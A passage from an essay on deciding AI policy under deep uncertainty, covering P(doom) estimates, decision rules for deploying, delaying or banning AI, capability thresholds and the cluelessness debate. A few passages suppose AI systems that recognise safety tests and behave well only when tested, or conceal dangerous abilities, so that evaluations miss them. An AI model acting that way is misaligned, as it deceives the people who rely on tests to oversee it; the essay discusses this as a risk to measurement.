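Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to someone quoting odds on a horse race without giving reasons, since others are free to ignore them. But they think a government owes the public an explanation when it uses a probability to restrict what people may do. A forecaster can honestly offer "10 per cent" as a personal estimate, but a minister would be wrong to restrict people on the basis of that number without explaining it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that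 stating probabilities makes people more accountable, because others can see who turns out to be right. This works well for forecasts of next year's AI progress, but not for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check one that came true.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that a forecast of 3 per cent for AI catastrophe may already assume that governments will act. Better forecasters would not solve this problem. The probability that an asteroid will destroy humanity is similarly lower if people would deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A government deciding what to do needs the probability of catastrophe under each policy, but most surveys provide only a single figure that combines the danger with a guess about the response.

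### Multiplying the ways to survive

Instead of judging the probability of catastrophe all at once, some authors divide it into steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful because of scientific barriers, or because people ban the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity. Failing that, people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. These four "survival stories" are a technical plateau (T), a cultural plateau (C), alignment (A) and oversight (O), and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail:

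P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Each factor is the probability that one story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every factor is 50 per cent, the product is 6.25 per cent. If every story has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the product is 0.01 per cent, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent.

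In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but shows how easily its result changes for someone who knows nothing about the factors and so gives the possibilities equal probabilities. People may need AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods rely on aligned AI, that half is useless once alignment has failed, and the chance that oversight fails rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Grossi then adds methods that depend on a ban, and finally considers survival stories nobody has thought of.

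| Assumption | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---:|
| Each story fails with probability one-half | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Half of the oversight methods need aligned AI | 0.5³ × 0.75 | 9.4% |
| A third need aligned AI and a third need a ban | 0.5³ × 0.833 | 10.4% |
| One catch-all story is added to the original four | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| Four unknown stories are added to the original four | 0.5⁸ | 0.39% |

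The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, though the person has claimed the same ignorance throughout. Changing the steps has a similar effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the probabilities that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that it resists correction even if it is aligned (p₄):

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to one-half gives 18.75 per cent. This result has the old fault of the equal-chances rule, which lets an engineer make a technology look safer by listing more ways for it to be safe.

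Some of Grossi's changes are more arbitrary than others. Anyone using the formula should allow for oversight by AI failing along with alignment, because there is a reason to think it would, but there is no such reason to count four unknown stories instead of one. Grossi concludes that the catch-all has no sensible number or range, and that P(doom) can be stated only by assuming something about it. That may go too far, since a range from 0 to 1 is always available. But with that range for the catch-all's chance of failing, the original calculation shows only that P(doom) is at most 6.25 per cent, and only if the other four factors are right.

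The factors may also be wrong together. Suppose survival stories fail either 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which, so both are treated as equally likely. Each story then has a 50 per cent chance of failing. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.1⁴ and 0.9⁴, or about 33 per cent, rather than the 6.25 per cent it would be if the failures were independent. Each failure would be evidence for the 90 per cent rate, so the conditional probabilities in the formula should be 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90. The formula allows for this, but someone who fills in the factors one at a time can easily miss it.

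Some dependence comes from how people respond to the danger. If a frightened public cuts off funding for AI research, and someone builds a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. In Grossi's example, a failed attempt at a cultural plateau makes oversight less likely to succeed. He compares this to nuclear power, where fear of accidents may have kept old reactors in use by discouraging work on safer ones.

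### Reporting a range

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates expressed his uncertainty about each step in a chain leading to a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as a range of probabilities. His best estimate of the overall risk was 1.6 per cent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. He argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

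For example, suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the product of the four probabilities is below 1 per cent, and the median product is 0.81 per cent. But in one combination all four probabilities are 0.9 and the product is about 66 per cent, which helps to raise the mean to 6.25 per cent.

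The median is a fair estimate of what the risk probably is, but it is the wrong figure for expected utility, because even a small chance of being in the very dangerous case matters to someone deciding how careful to be. Good's work on probabilities of probabilities implies that a person who gives a definite weight to every value ends up with the mean. A government that would not accept those weights can report the lowest and highest values instead, but here they range from one in 10,000 to about two-thirds.

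### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more dangers and estimate them with more discipline. It builds on a US programme for terrorism insurance, under which insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One such exercise described a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, time of day, quantity of explosive and wind direction.

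Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI. An agency, which could be a government body or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a disaster. Underwriters estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with earlier ones and publishes the result, then writes another story. Each round is supposed to identify some events that no one had imagined, before they happen.

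In the model behind the proposal, losses of a given kind occur as sudden jumps at random times. If disasters of that kind happen at an average rate of λ a year and cause an average loss of ξ, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The agency can add the expected losses from different kinds of disaster, as long as it does not count the same event twice. The figures below are invented.

| Disaster | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
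|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI disrupts air traffic | 1 in 50 | £5 billion | £100 million |
| AI causes a long power failure | 1 in 200 | £40 billion | £200 million |
| AI helps to create a new pathogen | 1 in 1,000 | £2,000 billion | £2,000 million |

The total is £2.3 billion a year. An analyst who used only past events would have estimated zero, since none of the three has happened. If the underwriters had given the pathogen one chance in 10,000, the total would be £0.5 billion. Most of the total comes from the pathogen, the event for which they have the least evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

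People tend to underestimate the probability of a vague category such as "everything else", and writing more detailed scenarios would help correct this. But detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, although each added detail makes the whole story less probable. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriters will restrain excessive pessimism by giving implausible stories low probabilities, and they want the people who write the stories to be independent of those who price them.

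The underwriters' incentives are also weaker than they look. An insurer that misjudged an air traffic failure would lose money and learn from the mistake, but after an extinction there would be no claims and no later cases to learn from. The method is therefore most useful for new kinds of disaster that humanity would survive. Carpenter and colleagues say the method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, because no number of rounds can show how many disasters remain unimagined.

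### Failures that tests have not found

Turing estimated the chance that the next observation would be of a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The same method seems to offer a way to estimate the chance of failures that no one has imagined. Suppose a company runs an AI system through 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and sorts its failures into kinds. If six kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 6/10,000, or 0.06 per cent. At that rate, if the public has ten million similar conversations with the system each day, about 6,000 of them will contain kinds of failure that the company has never seen.

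If the 10,000 tests produce no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A system that fails on average three times in 10,000 would still pass every test about 5 per cent of the time, and it would fail 3,000 times a day in public use.

These calculations are valid only if the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet. Testers usually choose their questions deliberately, and Carpenter and colleagues observe that testers can look only for dangers they have imagined. Asking nearly the same question five times may also produce the same failure five times. That kind of failure then no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate of unseen failures falls without good reason.

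After release, users find new purposes for the system and attackers search for weaknesses, so later conversations no longer come from the population that the company sampled. Even a perfect random sample of today's use would not cover a later version with new abilities, or one that works alongside many other AI systems.

Unlike bird counts, tests of an AI system can fail because the system recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations when it does not think anyone is testing it, and never when it does. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of them, and the company will underestimate the rate in public use by a factor of ten. If it recognises every test, it will be as likely to pass as a safe system, so passes will provide zero decibans of evidence for telling the two apart, however many there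 are.

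## Decision rules applied to AI policy, 2023 to 2026

A government that distrusts every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe still has to decide whether to allow the technology, slow it down or ban it. Since 2023, writers on AI policy have disagreed about whether this uncertainty favours going ahead or holding back.

### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions of an AI catastrophe. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began. It made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone who could replay history would keep printing. He considers AI just as unpredictable, so he thinks any specific long-term scenario,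 including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together.

Cowen also argues that nobody can choose to keep things as they are, because he expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end soon whatever anyone does. If the United States waited to build AI, China might build it instead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He also thinks AI offers great benefits, including help against other dangers to humanity. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", while supporting work to make AI safe, some of which he has funded. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thinks that worried people are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain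 risk.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, nobody could predict the result, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument and objected to each. The first is that any new danger is probably small because humanity has survived for so long. That depends on which past cases we count. None of roughly a hundred major inventions since farming killed everyone, but by his count a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out every time. The second is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. By that reasoning, thinking of more reasons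 for the alien ship's visit would make the ship safer. The third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These are good replies to the claim that uncertainty makes AI safe. Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, a probability of 50 per cent, is less convincing. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of Ramsey's carpet cannot give blue, red and green a probability of 50 per cent each, because the total would be 150 per cent. Alexander did not use the rule for AI. He put the probability of extinction at 33 per cent after thinking about the subject at length.

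Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, denied that extinction was one remote scenario among many. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, most outcomes are bad by his values, even if many of the detailed assumptions are wrong. If he is right, most of the scenarios added to a longer list would also be bad.

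Radical agnosticism alone does not support Cowen's conclusion. If the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, deploying, delaying and banning a technology are each the best choice for some value in that range. Cowen's case for going ahead depends on what would happen if America held back, which requires forecasts about rivals and treaties. Alexander's reply does not discuss this part of the case. Cowen does not contradict himself by relying on such forecasts, since he accepts that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. But someone who doubts those forecasts has little reason to accept his conclusion.

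### When Sunstein would use the worst-case rule

In 2024 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended the worst-case rule for a limited set of regulatory problems. Economists such as Milton Friedman had followed Savage in treating people as if they gave every event a probability. Sunstein replied that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but this would not show that the dogs face no uncertainty. He saw no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

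Sunstein thinks that regulators usually know something about a probability, and that they can sometimes decide without knowing it. For example, suppose a technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake wherever the true benefit lies in that range.

For harder cases, Sunstein considers Gardiner's version of the worst-case rule, which applies only when people care little about what they would give up. He objects that this makes the rule almost trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real precautions require much larger sacrifices, and removing every worst-case scenario for AI would mean losing great gains in money, health and safety. A country that paid to remove a thousand hazards of unknown probability might have nothing left to prevent a lesser disaster with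 a 90 per cent chance of happening.

He therefore asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Answering requires rough estimates of the gains and losses, but not their probabilities. If allowing a technology, compared with banning it, could bring a gain of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million, he might allow it even though the worst-case rule forbids it. In the earlier choice between deploying, delaying and banning a technology, delay is better than immediate deployment by his approach, because it cuts the largest possible loss from 1,000 to 90 and gives up only 30 units of benefit. His approach does not settle whether a ban is better than delay, since a ban would avoid the remaining loss of 90 but give up another 70 units of benefit.

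Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He also notes that earlier writers used the worst-case rule against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date. His conclusion is easiest to accept when the protective measure does not itself risk a catastrophe.

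### A careless rival

The table can also include a third state, in which the government's own version of the technology does limited damage, but a careless rival will deploy a far more dangerous version if the government holds back. Deploying first causes a loss of 200 units, and letting the rival go first causes a loss of 1,000.

| Act | Safe | Harmful | Careless rival | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
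|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1000 | −200 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Delay and test | 70 | −90 | −1000 | −1000 | 800 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | 800 |

All three acts now have the same worst outcome, so the worst-case rule no longer favours a ban. A small change in the damage done by the rival's version would break the tie. The rule would require immediate deployment if the damage were 1,001 units and forbid deployment if it were 999. Under minimax regret, delay ties with a ban. Because the worst outcomes are equal, Hurwicz's rule favours deployment if the best outcome gets any positive weight.

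People who want to pause AI development and people who want to race both apply the worst-case rule while leaving out one of the table's columns. Those who want a pause often argue that nobody should risk a catastrophe, but every act in the table risks one. Those who want to race argue that someone worse will build the technology anyway, but their own deployment could also cause a loss of 1,000 units.

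Probabilities make the disagreement clearer. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful and r the probability of the careless rival. The expected utilities are 100 − 1100p − 300r for deployment, 70 − 160p − 1070r for delay and −1000r for a ban. Deployment is better than delay when

p < (30 + 770r) / 940

Without a rival, this limit is about 0.032, as before, but it rises to 0.114 when r is 0.1 and to 0.278 when r is 0.3. Someone who puts p at 0.05 should therefore deploy if r is above about 0.02, while the threshold for someone who puts p at 0.30 is about 0.33. Cowen's argument thus requires very little evidence about rivals in the first case and a good deal in the second.

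A cautious decision rule can also favour racing. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30 and r anywhere from 0 to some upper limit. The lowest-expectation rule favours delay if the upper limit for r is below about 0.31 and deployment if it is above about 0.33. Between those values, it narrowly favours a ban. A government using this rule will therefore switch from delay to deployment if it becomes frightened enough of its rival.

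These calculations treat p and r as fixed, which may be wrong. A government that races has less time to make its own technology safe, so p may rise. Its rival may respond by cutting its own testing. An agreement between them could reduce the damage in the third column. Suppose a joint pause is worth 60 if the technology is safe and −90 if it is harmful. With a careless rival, it is worth −100 if the agreement holds and −1000 if the rival breaks it. When p is 0.05 and r is 0.1, immediate deployment has an expected utility of 15, and the joint pause is better only if the agreement has at least a 76 per cent chance of holding. The joint pause is better than delaying alone even if the agreement has only a 10 per cent chance of holding. The case for a pause depends heavily on whether anyone could enforce it, and on what its supporters would do if they failed to get an agreement.

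### Testing before the rival is ready

The case for testing first depends on how long the tests take. Delay does badly in the third column, where there is a careless rival, because it gives the rival time to act. Suppose the government can finish the earlier quick test, which is right 90 per cent of the time, before the rival is ready. If there is a careless rival, the technology passes as often as a safe one does. The government deploys the technology if it passes and bans it if it fails. Allowing for the test's errors, this plan is worth an average of 90 if the technology is safe, −100 if it is harmful and −280 if there is a careless rival.

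The quick test has a largest expected loss of 280 and a largest regret of 100, so it beats the other three acts under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret. As in the example of Savage's ladder, these figures depend on known error rates. A harmful technology that the test missed would still do 1,000 units of damage.

RAND researchers developed a method called robust decision-making to find acts that do tolerably under many different assumptions, even if they are not the best under any of them. Analysts run each act through many models, identify the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to deal with those conditions. The table shows a small-scale version of this, with expected utilities for five combinations of p and r.

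| p | r | Deploy now | Delay and test | Ban | Quick test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0 | 89 | 68.4 | 0 | 88.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | −1 | −252.6 | −300 | −22.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −40 | −53 | −100 | 34 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −230 | 22 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −320 | −299 | −300 | −78 |

Deployment does badly when harm is likely, and delay does badly when a rival is likely. Each of the three original acts is 250 or more units behind the best act in at least one row. The quick test is never more than 22 units behind, so a government could choose it without agreeing on p or r.

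The government would still have to know how accurate the test is. If harmful AI systems recognised the test and always passed it, the plan would be worth −1000 in the second state, and immediate deployment would be at least as good in every state. If the rival moved before the test was over, the third payoff would fall to −1000. Analysts have used robust decision-making mainly for problems such as water supply and flooding, where they can check their models of rivers and water demand against past records. They have no models of that quality for AI policy. The method can still show which assumptions matter, in this case the speed and accuracy of the test. A government can improve both by preparing its tests before it needs them.

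### Steps that can be reversed

Being able to withdraw the technology would matter more to this decision than a precise estimate of p. The payoff of −1000 is for a harmful deployment that nobody can undo. If the government could withdraw the technology after a tenth of the damage, the payoff would be −100. In the original problem without a rival, deployment would then be the best act whenever p was below 0.5, instead of only below 0.032.

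Some AI decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Even a model that the company runs itself may become hard to withdraw once hospitals or banks rely on it. The company can also release a model to a few users first and watch for problems.

Holding back can be irreversible too. A government that delays for a year may give a rival a lead it can never make up, and a ban may drive away the researchers the government would need if it changed its mind. Someone comparing two acts therefore has to ask what each would make impossible later, instead of relying on an inclination to wait.

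### Acting on capability thresholds

Some AI laws and company policies base their requirements on something measurable rather than on an estimated probability of disaster. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons.

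The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. Tests measure those abilities more directly, provided the model does not conceal them.

A threshold can help people who disagree about p to agree on a plan. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of harm at 0.01 and another at 0.07. In the problem without a rival, the first would deploy at once and the second would delay. But if they can use the quick test, both should agree to deploy after a pass and delay after a failure, because that plan is best at either probability.

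The plan to delay deployment if the model fails still assumes a rough value for p, the probability of harm before the test, without stating it. The plan is best only if p is between about 0.004 and 0.08. Below that range, the government should deploy even after a failure. Above it, a failure should lead to a ban, and above about 0.23 the government should not deploy even after a pass. Anyone who moves the pass mark or decides how strong the extra safeguards should be is changing the assumption about p.

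Companies must make a further judgement when results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Like the lowest-expectation rule, this policy responds to the highest plausible level of danger. By contrast, OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This takes account of careless rivals, but if every company did the same, one careless release could weaken the safeguards of all of them.

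### Conventions, buffers and open options

Post-Keynesian economists, who build on Keynes's view that some probabilities cannot be calculated, have looked for ways to live with uncertainty instead of measuring it. Paul Davidson argued that past frequencies are a poor guide to an economy because people's beliefs and decisions keep changing it. Shackle described some choices as crucial experiments, which destroy the conditions for making the same choice again. Hyman Minsky, who studied financial crises, favoured institutions that limit losses whatever causes them, such as a central bank that lends to other banks in a panic.

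The ideas of Keynes and Knight suggest that people facing deep uncertainty should protect conventions that work, keep their options open and build buffers against mistakes. For AI, that might mean releasing systems in stages, keeping power grids and payment systems able to run without AI, and setting up teams to respond to accidents. None of these steps requires estimating the probability of harm, and most would help against dangers that nobody has thought of.

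The most convincing part of this advice is to keep buffers against disasters that people would survive. Buffers would help little against extinction, because nobody would be left to lend or repair anything. Conventions are a weaker guide because, as Keynes warned, they can collapse suddenly. If Cowen is right that AI is ending a long period of stability, this is a bad time to rely on conventions. Keeping options open is sensible when one choice clearly preserves more of them, but deploying AI and holding it back may each close off important options.

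### When nobody can rank the consequences

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that impartial altruists face a deeper problem. They want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do good.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) argues from three main premises that there are no impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. First, an altruist who prefers one act on impartial grounds needs a reason to expect its total consequences to be better. Second, someone who understands those consequences too coarsely cannot have such a reason. Third, everyone's understanding of the consequences for the whole future is that coarse.

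DiGiovanni applies this to work on preventing AI from taking control away from people. The total value of success depends on whether people would make better use of the rest of space than AI systems would, and on what any other civilisations might do there. The work could also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or affect a race that ends in war. He thinks any precise figure for the balance of good and harm would be arbitrary, and that small changes to the assumptions could make it positive or negative. He does not claim that the harm outweighs the good.

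One response is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers in *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* that discovering a new consideration also gives evidence about those still undiscovered, and that this evidence is unlikely to leave the two sides exactly balanced. Another response is to copy what has worked before. Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism, imagined an altruist in 1800 who could have done well by promoting peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection. DiGiovanni agrees, but thinks the example shows little about the far future, because the human biology and ordinary social forces that shaped the next two centuries on Earth may not shape a future of superintelligent machines spreading through space.

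He also does not think a small, certain benefit can settle the matter. Suppose a donation is certain to do 10 units of good this year, but its other effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The total could be anything from −990 to 1,010, so the donor cannot say that giving is better than doing nothing unless they have a reason to leave the other effects out of the comparison.

DiGiovanni thinks people still have reasons to act. They can be guided by honesty and compassion, and by smaller aims in familiar settings, where fewer unknown effects matter. His argument therefore applies less to a ministry trying to prevent accidents in its own country over the next ten years than to a charity trying to improve the next million years. It could still apply to the ministry, because he suggests that the arrival of superintelligent AI could be strange enough to cause the same problem in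 the near term.

### Prizes for refuting him

In *Announcing* (2026), Tremlett and Aldred invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument or on how to act if it is right. They offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for a decisive answer. According to Aldred's *Results* (2026), there were 76 entries, and the judges did not award the large prize. The judges included DiGiovanni, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, who works for the organisation that paid for the prizes. None of the judges had significantly changed their mind.

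Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. His essay uses the argument for Levi's rule, in which tossing a coin to choose between two drugs was better than giving the painkiller, whatever the cause of the disease. In the same way, an altruist who knows almost nothing about the probabilities can still reject any act that is not best under any admissible probability. This contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that there are never impartial grounds for preferring one act to another.

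Such acts are hard to find in real life. Thornley suggested comparing an act with its closest neighbours. He thought giving a charity $5 could be ruled out because nobody could plausibly come to believe that it was better than giving both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might tie with its neighbours for best, and Thornley agreed that his test fails. The theoretical point still holds, but his remaining test is much harder to apply.

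Clifton also objected that an act can be best under one probability and terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one view of the future, while another view strongly favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule could permit either, so it would not help someone choose between them.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, criticises a different part of the argument in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. His target is the maximality rule, under which one act is better than another only if it is better under every admissible probability. A single probability can therefore block a preference that all the others strongly support. Suppose an act might prevent a group from being tortured for life, or at worst add a nanosecond of torture. If even one admissible probability favoured doing nothing,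 the maximality rule would not rank the act as better.

Vinding proposes that one act can be better than another to a degree. When neither is better under every probability, he takes the midpoint of each act's range of expected utilities and calculates

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

In the problem without a rival, with p between 0.01 and 0.30, the value of deployment ranges from −230 to 89 and that of delay from 22 to 68.4. The maximality rule does not rank them, because deployment is better when p is 0.01. Vinding's formula favours delay to a degree of about 0.63, which seems fair, since deploying wrongly could lose far more value than delaying wrongly.

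Clifton pointed out that adding the same background prospect to both acts can reverse the formula's result, as it can under the lowest-expectation rule. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable if people care about the range of total outcomes, and that better formulas may exist. DiGiovanni worries about applying the formula to the far future, where he sees no reason to think the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom, so he cannot tell whether the midpoint is positive or negative. The formula is therefore more useful to the government in the example, which has fairly definite limits for p, than to someone trying to improve the whole future.

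The other second-prize essay defends a method called bottom-up bracketing, which starts with individual people instead of total welfare. The altruist asks whether an act would make each person better or worse off, and sets aside everyone for whom there is no answer. If a medicine would clearly help one patient and its effects on everyone else are unclear, the altruist decides based on the patient's interest. Unknown effects therefore need not cancel out a known benefit. The judges doubted that the method would help much in practice, because a donation today might be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no way to weigh one group against the other. The answer can also depend on how we identify people who do not exist yet, since different choices lead to different people being born.

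Other critics questioned how far doubt should spread. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, which appeared too late for the contest, compares DiGiovanni's position to radical scepticism, which would leave people with hardly any beliefs. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler starts with a button that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and suggests adding doubts and possible side effects one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. He does not claim to have found an AI policy for which the preference stays justified, but his approach makes the disagreement more specific. DiGiovanni would have to show which added doubt makes the preference arbitrary, and his critics would have to show that a real policy can avoid it.
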